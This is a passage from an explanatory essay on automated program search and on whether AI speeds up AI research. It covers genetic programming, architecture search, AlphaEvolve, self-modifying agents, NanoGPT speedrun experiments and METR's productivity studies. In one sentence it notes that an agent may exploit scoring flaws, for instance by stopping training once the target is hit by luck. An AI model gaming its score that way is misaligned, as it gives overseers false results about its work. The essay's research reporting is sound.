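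"Find a better way to train models" is hardly a specification. A team can make the goal exact by asking for a higher score on some test, but a method might raise that score without making models better at anything else. Someone then has to judge whether the result is a real advance, and how well AI systems can do that is a separate question.

Under Amdahl's law, automating the coding can still speed up the work greatly when people must specify it, provided that specifying takes a small share of the total time. Suppose a researcher spends two hours deciding what to try and engineers spend 80 hours writing the code. If a model writes the code instantly, that round of work becomes 41 times faster, even though a person still makes every decision. If the round also includes a 70-hour experiment, it becomes only about twice as fast, because the experiment takes 70 of the remaining 72 hours.

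## Why did evolved programs and early automated machine learning stay narrow?

If a computer can score programs automatically, it can try many of them, keep the ones that score best and vary those, instead of deriving a program from a specification. Researchers have used this method since the 1950s, first on short programs and later on designs for neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI. It worked mostly on narrow problems, because random changes rarely improve a large program and few problems have a reliable score that takes little computation. Language models now suggest much better changes, but the method still needs such a score.

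### Friedberg's learning machine

In 1958 Friedberg described an experiment in which a computer learned to write its own programs. It started with random programs of 64 instructions, ran each one and recorded whether it succeeded. For each position, it gradually came to favour the instruction that had most often been there when a program succeeded. One task was to output 1 if two stored digits were both 1, and 0 otherwise.

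The machine did learn a few tasks as simple as this, but it took about a thousand times as long as picking programs at random would have. One problem was that an instruction is rarely good or bad by itself. Copying a digit into location 5, for example, is useful only if a later instruction reads location 5. Another problem was that every program simply succeeded or failed, so nothing distinguished a nearly correct program from a hopeless one. Because the machine changed one instruction at a time, it spent most of its time on programs very similar to ones that had already failed, whereas random picking tried something completely different each time.

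After Friedberg, Dunham and North made several changes, the machine in *A Learning Machine* (1959) did only slightly worse than chance. They had more success when they split a problem into parts and tackled them in order of difficulty.

### Breeding a formula

Genetic programming randomly varies a population of programs and uses an automatic score, called a fitness function, to select which ones to keep. Unlike Friedberg's score, a fitness function usually gives partial credit.

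*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a teaching example, starts with a population of only four random programs. The goal is to find a program that gives the same values as *x*² + *x* + 1 for every *x* between −1 and 1. The fitness function measures the area between a program's curve and the target curve, so lower scores are better and 0 is perfect.

| Program | Score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
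| *x* + 1 | 0.67 | Copied, and used for crossover |
| *x*² + 1 | 1.00 | Used for crossover |
| 2 | 1.70 | Mutated |
| *x* | 2.67 | Dropped |

The computer stores each program as a tree, with an operation at the top and its inputs on the branches below. The tree for *x*² + 1 has a plus sign at the top, with *x* × *x* on one branch and 1 on the other. The next generation comes from three operations:

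- Reproduction copies a good program unchanged, in this case *x* + 1.
- Mutation, as the tutorial *Genetic Programming* (2011) defines it, randomly alters a randomly chosen part of one program. The 2 might become *x* − 1, for example.
- Crossover takes a branch from one program and puts it in place of a branch of another. If the whole of *x* + 1 replaces the first *x* in *x* × *x* + 1, the result is (*x* + 1) × *x* + 1, which equals *x*² + *x* + 1.

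The new program scores 0, so the search ends after one generation. This did not take much luck, because three of the 15 ways to put a branch of *x* + 1 into the tree for *x*² + 1 give the right answer. In a program with hundreds of branches, a far smaller proportion of the possible changes would help.

### Results that matched human inventors

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that Koza, the method's best-known advocate, considered as good as human work. A result could qualify, for example, by matching a past patent or by being worth publishing in its own right. The list includes antennas, lens systems, electrical circuits and algorithms for quantum computers.

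One run designed a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first generation had a single working capacitor, which filters a signal slightly. The final circuit was a ladder of seven capacitors and seven inductors, a design covered by a patent from 1917. The search could reach this design in small steps because even one capacitor earned partial credit. The search did not always reproduce the human design, though. When Koza's group used it to find circuits that did the same jobs as six patented in 2000 and 2001, only one of the six results infringed the corresponding patent.

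Koza claimed that the results had grown with computing power, and listed the five machines on which the group had worked.

| Machine | Years | Speed compared with the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| Transtech, 64 processors | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| Parsytec, 64 processors | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| Alpha, 70 processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
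| Pentium II, 1,000 processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The last machine was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec but produced the same number of results, although in less time and on harder problems. Over the period, the group went from solving toy problems to matching old patents, then recent ones. Finally, a run of nearly 29 days on the fastest machine, more than eight times the usual length, led to two new inventions that received a patent. Each of these advances took roughly ten times as much computing as the one before.

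Koza expected faster computers to bring a growing flow of such results. The extra speed came from outside genetic programming, through chip makers and the purchase of more processors. An evolved lens system did not make genetic programming better at designing the next one, so the feedback gain *k* was close to zero.

### Why larger programs were out of reach

Evolution has to score a very large number of candidates. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) used a population of 1,000 programs for up to 1,200 generations, so one run could score 1.2 million programs. This was feasible because the programs were tiny. If scoring each program had taken five minutes, a full run would have taken more than 11 years on one machine. For most of the results on Koza's list, the simulators that tested the designs used most of the computing time, so breeding the programs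 faster would have saved little.

Useful changes also become rarer as programs grow, because the parts have to fit together. A filter with two capacitors and two inductors works only if all four have suitable positions and values. If each random change has a 1 in 50 chance of being right, the chance that two are right at the same time is 1 in 2,500, and for four it is about 1 in 6 million. Evolution avoids this problem only when each change improves the score by itself. Similarly, small changes to EURISKO's longer rules almost always produced something useless.

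Many programming tasks have no graded score that would reward such small steps. For example, a decryption program that gets nine of its ten steps right will usually print gibberish, just like one that gets none right. Koza thought the method most promising where an approximate solution was acceptable, the objective was clear and a good simulator existed. Antenna design fits these conditions much better than payroll software does.

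Somebody also has to supply correct answers to test the programs against. Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, point out that genetic programming usually needs a huge number of these test examples, which people often have to prepare by hand. The resulting code also tends to be bloated and hard to understand, so a company would find it very hard to maintain for years, as most business software requires.

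### Evolution against language models

Early language models did no better than genetic programming on small programming exercises. Sobania and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant based on a language model, on two standard sets of tasks. Copilot solved 24 of the 29 tasks in the older set and 15 of the 25 in the newer one. The best published results for genetic programming were 25 and 17.

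The scoring method favored genetic programming, because it counted a task as solved if any run in any published study had solved it, while Copilot had at most ten attempts per task. Sobania and colleagues still concluded that only Copilot was ready for practical use, because genetic programming took too long and produced poor code.

Hernandez and colleagues later compared PushGP, a leading genetic programming system, with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 25 tasks in the newer set. Each system had 100 attempts at every task. PushGP, which learns only from examples of inputs and correct outputs, solved 17 tasks at least once. GPT-4o solved 15 from examples alone, 13 from a written description and 18 from both. Together they solved 23.

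These totals hide a large difference in reliability. PushGP produced a program to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers in 14 of its 100 runs, while GPT-4o succeeded every time from a description. GPT-4o had presumably seen many such programs, whereas PushGP had to build one from scratch. Cutting the number of examples from 200 to 50 reduced PushGP's total to 14 tasks but made no difference to GPT-4o when it also had the description.

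GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. But search still had advantages on some problems with exact specifications. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared GPT-5 with specialised tools that construct programs by logic and systematic search, without evolution. The tools were faster in all four areas tested, and solved about as many problems as GPT-5 or more. However, GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a company would normally let a model check its answer and try again.

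### Searching for neural networks

Genetic programming never became a common way to write software, but a similar search method became popular for designing AI systems. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google started to automate the design of a neural network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. People had previously designed architectures largely by trial and error. In the automated version, one neural network generated architectures for others. The computer trained each new network, measured how accurately it recognised small photographs, and used the result to improve the next architectures.

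This method, neural architecture search, produced a network about as good as the best human designs. It took a great deal of computation because scoring each design required training a whole network. The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 chips for 28 days.

The computing needed for these searches soon fell. In 2017 Zoph, Le and two colleagues had the search design only a small block of layers, which they repeated many times to make a full network. That took 500 chips four days. In 2018 another group that included Le cut the search to less than 16 hours on one chip. The group trained one large network that contained all the candidates, so the candidates shared trained weights and did not each have to be trained from scratch.

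Shared training reduced the computation needed to score each design, but it also made the scores less reliable, since a design that did well as part of the large network did not always do well when trained alone. It was also unclear how much the method for choosing designs contributed. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar replaced that method with random choice and kept the shared training. Their network misclassified about 2.85 percent of the test photographs on average, against 2.76 percent for a leading search method. On a language task, the random search did slightly better.

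Random search can do this well only if most of the available designs are good. People had chosen the search space, the set of architectures the computer could consider. They had drawn on years of experience with networks that worked to decide which kinds of layer to allow, how many to put in a block and how to stack the blocks. If nearly all the designs in a search space are between 96 and 97.5 percent accurate, the best of a few dozen random picks will be close to the best one available, and even a perfect search could add only a few tenths of a point.

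### Starting from almost nothing

In 2020 Le and three colleagues at Google tried to leave out most of this human knowledge. Their system, AutoML-Zero, used evolution to build complete learning methods from basic mathematical operations, such as adding and multiplying lists of numbers. Each candidate had one part for setting things up, one for making predictions and one for learning from mistakes. All three were empty when the search began.

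Evolution rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them, then added several improvements that researchers already knew. On simple image tasks, the best result was about 84 percent accurate, compared with 82 percent for a small network designed by hand. This was impressive for a search that started with empty programs, but people had known the methods it found for decades. Good programs were also very rare in the search space, perhaps as few as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task.

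Building a lot of human knowledge into the search space made the search easy but left little to discover. With almost none built in, there was much more to discover, but the search was very slow.

Companies did adopt some results of automated search. EfficientNet, a 2019 family of image-recognition networks, grew out of a small network that a search had found. People then worked out a rule for enlarging it. Google also used search to design networks that run efficiently on phones. Many language models contain a variant of Swish, a simple function that a search picked out in 2017. But people designed the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models.

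Most of these gains did not feed back into the search. Recognising photographs faster on a phone does not help design the next network. Functions like Swish can make training slightly more efficient, so later experiments need slightly less compute, but this feedback is very weak.

### Language models suggest the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, keeps the population and the fitness function but replaces random variation with a language model. It works as follows:

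- A person provides a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes the code that scores the result.
- AlphaEvolve picks one of the better programs so far and shows it to Google's model Gemini, together with other successful attempts and their scores.
- Gemini suggests a change to the code.
- AlphaEvolve runs the new program, often on easy tests first so as not to waste time on failures. Good programs join the population.

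AlphaEvolve improved software that Google uses. It found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. It also made a kernel, a short, heavily used routine that runs on an AI chip, 23 percent faster on average. This kernel multiplies large tables of numbers when Google trains Gemini, and speeding it up cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

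Gemini was therefore helping to speed up its own training, a feedback loop that Koza's antennas and lenses never formed. The loop was weak, though. Making a routine 23 percent faster saves about 19 percent of the time it takes. If that saving was 1 percent of the total training time, the routine took up only about 5 percent of the total, so even an instant version would save no more than that. To keep speeding up training, AlphaEvolve would have to find one such routine after another. Slightly faster training is very unlikely to bring *k* close to 1 by itself.

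AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks or months of expert work to days of automated experiments. That might matter more than the 1 percent, because it freed the engineers for other work.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a language model plus a program that lets it read files, edit code and run tests. Because that program is also code, the agent can try to improve it. More than 20 years ago, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would be an improvement. Schlak (2026) notes in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that such proofs are extremely hard to construct.

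In 2025, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and several colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses tests instead of proofs. An agent edits its own code, and the new version tries to fix a set of real software bugs. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including mediocre ones, because these sometimes lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50 percent of the bugs, up from 20 percent. Its changes included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several possible solutions.

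Self-improvement produced some of the gain, since scores rose less when the original agent made all the changes. But the language model inside the agent stayed the same. Better editing tools let the model use more of the ability it already had, and those gains presumably run out. Improving the model would require new training, which costs far more than testing an agent on some bugs.

Researchers disagree about how far this will go. Clune told Schlak there was a 10 percent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. He has a financial interest in the forecast, because he co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI. Zitong Yang, who was about to join OpenAI, was more doubtful. He said people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, and that the biggest gap was in judging whether the results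 are good.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight chips. It is useful for comparing people with AI agents because it is scored in seconds and every record is public.

In April, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Much of this came from known techniques. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3 times faster, and inventions another 1.6 times. Inventions became more common later, once contributors had used up most of the known techniques.

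Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and none as a new invention. One agent found that the code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a mistake people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since most of the recent human records were similar. We also don't know how many failed attempts came before these four records or how closely people directed the agents.

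In a second study in July, METR (2026) ran six models on their own, starting from a record set in March. Each run was limited to $10,000 and five days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. METR estimated from interviews that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1 percent. The agents were cheaper than people for the first small gains, but people were the better investment for budgets above about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These break-even points depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If each 1 percent takes only $1,000 of human labour, both break-even points fall below $200.

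The contest's maintainer thought most of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". There were exceptions, such as when GPT-5.5 found from its training logs that loading the data was slow and rewrote that part of the program. The maintainer considered this the best idea of all.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment that included newer models. In it, 18 models made 153 runs, without internet access, on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents began with a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human record.

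| Experiment | Model | Improvement on the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from a recent record | GPT-5.5 | About 1% less time |
| METR, from a recent record | Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% less time |
| Prime Intellect, from an older baseline | GPT-5.5 | 1.7% fewer steps |
| Prime Intellect, from an older baseline | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% fewer steps |
| Prime Intellect, from an older baseline | Fable 5 | 17.1% fewer steps |

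The different starting points probably explain much of the difference between the two results for Opus 4.8. People had already gone far beyond Prime Intellect's baseline, so the agents could make progress with methods similar to ones in the research literature. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. METR's agents started from a record that already included most of the easy improvements. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5 could advance the human record at anything like the same rate. Still, Fable 5 cut twice as many steps as Opus 4.8 in the same experiment, which shows rapid progress between models.

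### Better suggestions still need a score

Language models remove much of the difficulty with random changes because they rarely suggest complete nonsense and can change several parts of a program together. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it started testing pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together, which random variation would find only by luck.

A search with better suggestions also needs to score fewer candidates. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in METR's experiment, while a run of PushGP can test 1.2 million programs. At a minute and a half of training per candidate, testing 650 variants takes about 16 hours and testing 1.2 million takes more than three years. Even so, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of METR's runs, so cheaper language models would have saved little. METR thought a better setup would have needed fewer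 experiments, though.

The scores also have to be reliable, because a search that keeps the best of many results tends to keep lucky ones. The time the same training program takes to reach the target varies slightly from run to run. If this random variation is typically about 0.3 percent and an agent tries 650 changes that all do nothing, the luckiest will look about 1 percent faster, which is as much as GPT-5.5 really gained. Averaging eight runs of each variant reduces the false gain to about a third of a percent but takes eight times as much computing. In METR's experiment, the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when people repeated the measurements.

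Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had the same winning ideas, and that the best models stood out for how they tested those ideas. They repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run or because of a bug in their own code. This skill gets more information out of each score, but the agent still needs a score to work from. An agent may also exploit flaws in the scoring, for example by stopping training as soon as the model it is training happens to reach the target.

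For some AI research, a fair test takes much more than a minute and a half of training. METR notes that the value of a new training method for the largest models may become clear only after millions of dollars' worth of computing. At $1 million per test, trying 650 variants would cost $650 million. Researchers therefore try ideas on small models first and hope that the gains carry over. This worked for Muon, a training method invented by a contributor to the speedrun and later adopted by the developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2. It may work less well for the agents' discoveries so far, since the speedrun's maintainer expected many of them to be less useful for other models.

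## Does faster coding now make AI research faster?

Coding is only part of AI research, so faster coding can speed up the whole process only so much, as was true of 4GL projects. The limit is looser now because coding seems to take up more of an AI researcher's time, and language models also help with debugging, running experiments and analysing results. At the leading companies, research labour is probably between 1.5 and 3 times as productive as it would be without AI. But nobody has measured this directly, and people's estimates of their own productivity gains have been badly wrong before.

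### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, by May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines of code its engineers merged into the company's shared code. That share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president gave a similar percentage in April 2026 for code that the company's models had written or co-written.

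The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. In the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its 2021–2024 level.

The 80 percent figure shows who wrote the code but not how much time this saved. The Fortran compiler wrote every machine instruction, and we know how much that saved only because somebody kept records of the costs.

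The eightfold figure is closer to a measure of productivity, but it counts lines regardless of their value, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. It is also an average over contributors, so a few people who run many AI agents could account for much of the rise. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 the rate was 14 times as high. Programmers' productivity probably rose far less than that over the same period.

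Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not save four years of work, because it would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long.

Epoch AI, a research institute, looked for a similar change among 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had three language models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the changes from 8 percent of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 would have taken more than 24 hours per day's output, up from 2 percent of days a year earlier. The estimates are rough, since the highest of the three was typically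 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### The trial with early-2025 tools

The best-known experiment on AI and programming found that AI slowed developers down, but it tested tools from early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They worked on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

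The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a random draw decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also skip the AI tools if they expected no benefit.

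Tasks took 19 percent longer on average when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The table applies this result and people's estimates to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
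| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about the effect of AI, and weeks of using the tools barely changed their minds.

METR studied screen recordings and interviews to find out why AI tools had slowed the developers down, and found evidence for five of 21 possible causes. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects extremely well. The projects were large and complicated, and depended on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the AI's code.

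Several of these causes matter less for AI research, which involves writing many short programs for new experiments. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects. The models have also improved a great deal since then. So the 19 percent slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of AI tools at the end of 2026, but the trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much these tools help them.

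### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who brought more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) announced that it no longer considered the results reliable and would change the design. The main problem was that many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept this condition.

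A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. If AI saves 80 percent of the time on three of them and nothing on the rest, all ten take 15.2 hours instead of 20, a saving of 24 percent. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

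It had also become unclear how many hours to count for each task, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy. And some never finished the tasks they had been randomly assigned to do by hand.

When allowed to use AI, the original developers took 18 percent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a time saving of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

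Both of METR's intervals include zero time saved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, because the developers and tasks missing from the trial were the ones AI would have helped most, but the trial can't show how large the speedup is. METR's ideas for replacing the trial include shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

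### Three answers to "how much faster?"

Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. The number depends on which tasks are counted, because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them quick. In May, METR (2026) distinguished three measures of uplift, and *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) provides the mathematics for them.

The table applies them to an invented researcher who spends four hours a day coding and four on other work, both before and after AI makes coding eight times faster. It assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of code and other work.

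| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on the old tasks | The old day's work takes 4.5 hours instead of 8 | 1.8 |
| Uplift in value | √8 | 2.8 |
| Uplift on the new tasks | The new day's work would once have taken 36 hours | 4.5 |

All three numbers describe the same day. The first is the speedup Amdahl's law gives if the mix of tasks stays the same. The value of the work rises by more than that, because the researcher can spend the saved time on more coding. But it rises by less than 4.5 times, because much of the extra code wasn't worth writing when coding took longer. This ordering holds as long as people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks sensibly.

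METR calls a job that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand but isn't very important to the project. Counting the week as time saved would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

Such tasks may be common. In another study from February, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long as with AI, depending on the person. One staff member looked back at eight finished changes and thought that about three and a half of them would not have been made without AI. Those changes made up nearly half of the estimated time for all eight. METR therefore regards the 1.5 to 13 range as a rough upper limit on uplift.

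### Kwa's calculation

In July, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate how much more researchers there were achieving. Thomas Kwa works at METR, where some colleagues disagree with the argument. It rests on four assumptions:

- An average line of code is as useful as it was before AI.
- Researchers used to spend half their time coding.
- AI does nothing to speed up the other half.
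- Researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most valuable research.

In the simplest model, research output depends on code and other work as it does in the table above. Uplift is then 8 to the power of one half, or 2.83.

Kwa shows that once we know how much code people produce, the answer hardly depends on whether code and other research work are complements or substitutes.

Let *g* be the number of times faster coding has become. Code output rises by *g* times the change in the share of the day that people spend coding. Uplift is

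*U* = [½ × *g*^(σ − 1) + ½]^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. For each σ, the table shows the value of *g* that makes code output rise eightfold.

| σ | Coding speed-up (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
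| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are complements, sensible researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. With σ at 0.5, coding falls from 50 to 17 percent of their day. For code output to rise eightfold despite this, coding must have become about 23 times faster. The drop in coding time leaves much more time for other work. With σ at 2, researchers move most of their time into coding, so a speed-up of only 4.8 times explains the same code output. The overall gain in research is nearly equal in the two cases, because extra code is less useful in the case where coding speeds up more.

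The uplift estimates are this close partly by luck. The main effect of σ on uplift disappears when output rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is near 8. If useful code had only tripled, the same formulas would give an uplift of 1.9 when σ is 0.5 and 1.6 when σ is 2.

The calculation also limits how strong the bottleneck can be. If each unit of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the output of both, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa considers any σ below 0.5 implausible because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend very little time on code. Companies could check this by recording how researchers spend their time, which Chan and colleagues recommend for other reasons as well.

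### What could bring the number down

The result depends much more on the share of time that coding used to take than on σ. Kwa chose a share of one half because it was about the middle of the answers people gave, but admits to substantial uncertainty. In the simplest model, uplift is 2 if the share was one third, and lower if the share was smaller. With the 20 to 30 percent that Fisher gave for older software projects, uplift would be between 1.5 and 1.9.

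AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa uses 1.83 as an uncertain middle estimate, which reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. He combines this with a more detailed model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. But he doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output still rose to 8 times that level in the second quarter of 2026.

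Code that takes little effort to write may also be worth less. Kwa mentions colleagues who built a web page for watching long agent runs, or redid a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check. The model already accounts for some decline in value as people write more code, but only if they stop when their time would be better spent elsewhere. They may keep coding past that point, since coding with agents can be fun. If much of the new code went into products rather than research, the effect on research would be even smaller.

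Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful output has risen only about 2.5-fold. The simplest model then gives an uplift of 1.6.

Kwa's calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, which lowers the result. If AI also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. But Rush's discounts seem quite plausible, so the calculation supports a range of about 1.5 to 3 better than it supports a minimum of 2.

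These numbers all refer to research labour. Overall progress speeds up less because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that overall progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 in labour would then make progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had brought it "well short of" a doubling in overall progress. By November, however, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the improvement on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace.

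### Asking the staff

A company can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, using three versions of the question, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One would expect this difference if people spent some of their time on Cadillac tasks. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys also think of the tasks they do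 now, although Anthropic's March poll asked about projects they would have worked on anyway.

There are several reasons to think even the lower figures are too high. Respondents recalled an uplift in value of 1.3 for March 2025, while METR's first trial, which covered that month, measured a slowdown. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks were different. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

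The sample may also be biased, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those most interested in AI may have been the most likely to reply.

METR was more critical of the staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating R&D. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. It now advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to question managers or productivity researchers rather than the people who use the tools.

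Surveys can still help track a trend. If the same people answer the same question every few months and the typical answer goes from 1.5 to 3, something has probably changed, even if both numbers are too high.

### What researchers delegate, and what they keep

4GLs could write code but could not find out why a program had failed. Language models often can, and they can also take on other parts of research. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days.

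Researchers also delegate experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting program had a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up far less.

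In one case, Claude agents carried out nearly a whole research project on how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, which took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. They came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

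According to Anthropic, people still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust, and recognise when an approach is a dead end. They also review code, and this has become a bottleneck. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day checking colleagues' code, reviewing eight times as much would take the whole working day. Other companies may have a similar problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than output.

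Part of the review can be automated as well. Claude now checks every proposed change at Anthropic before engineers merge it. When the company ran this check on old code, it found that the check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai.

Anthropic argues that research would keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still had to do 5 percent of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research labour could become at most 20 times as productive under Amdahl's law. If people had to do 25 percent, it could become at most 4 times as productive. Anthropic has not published a measurement of people's share, which may grow as agents produce more results for them to judge.

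## Is computing power for experiments now the limit?

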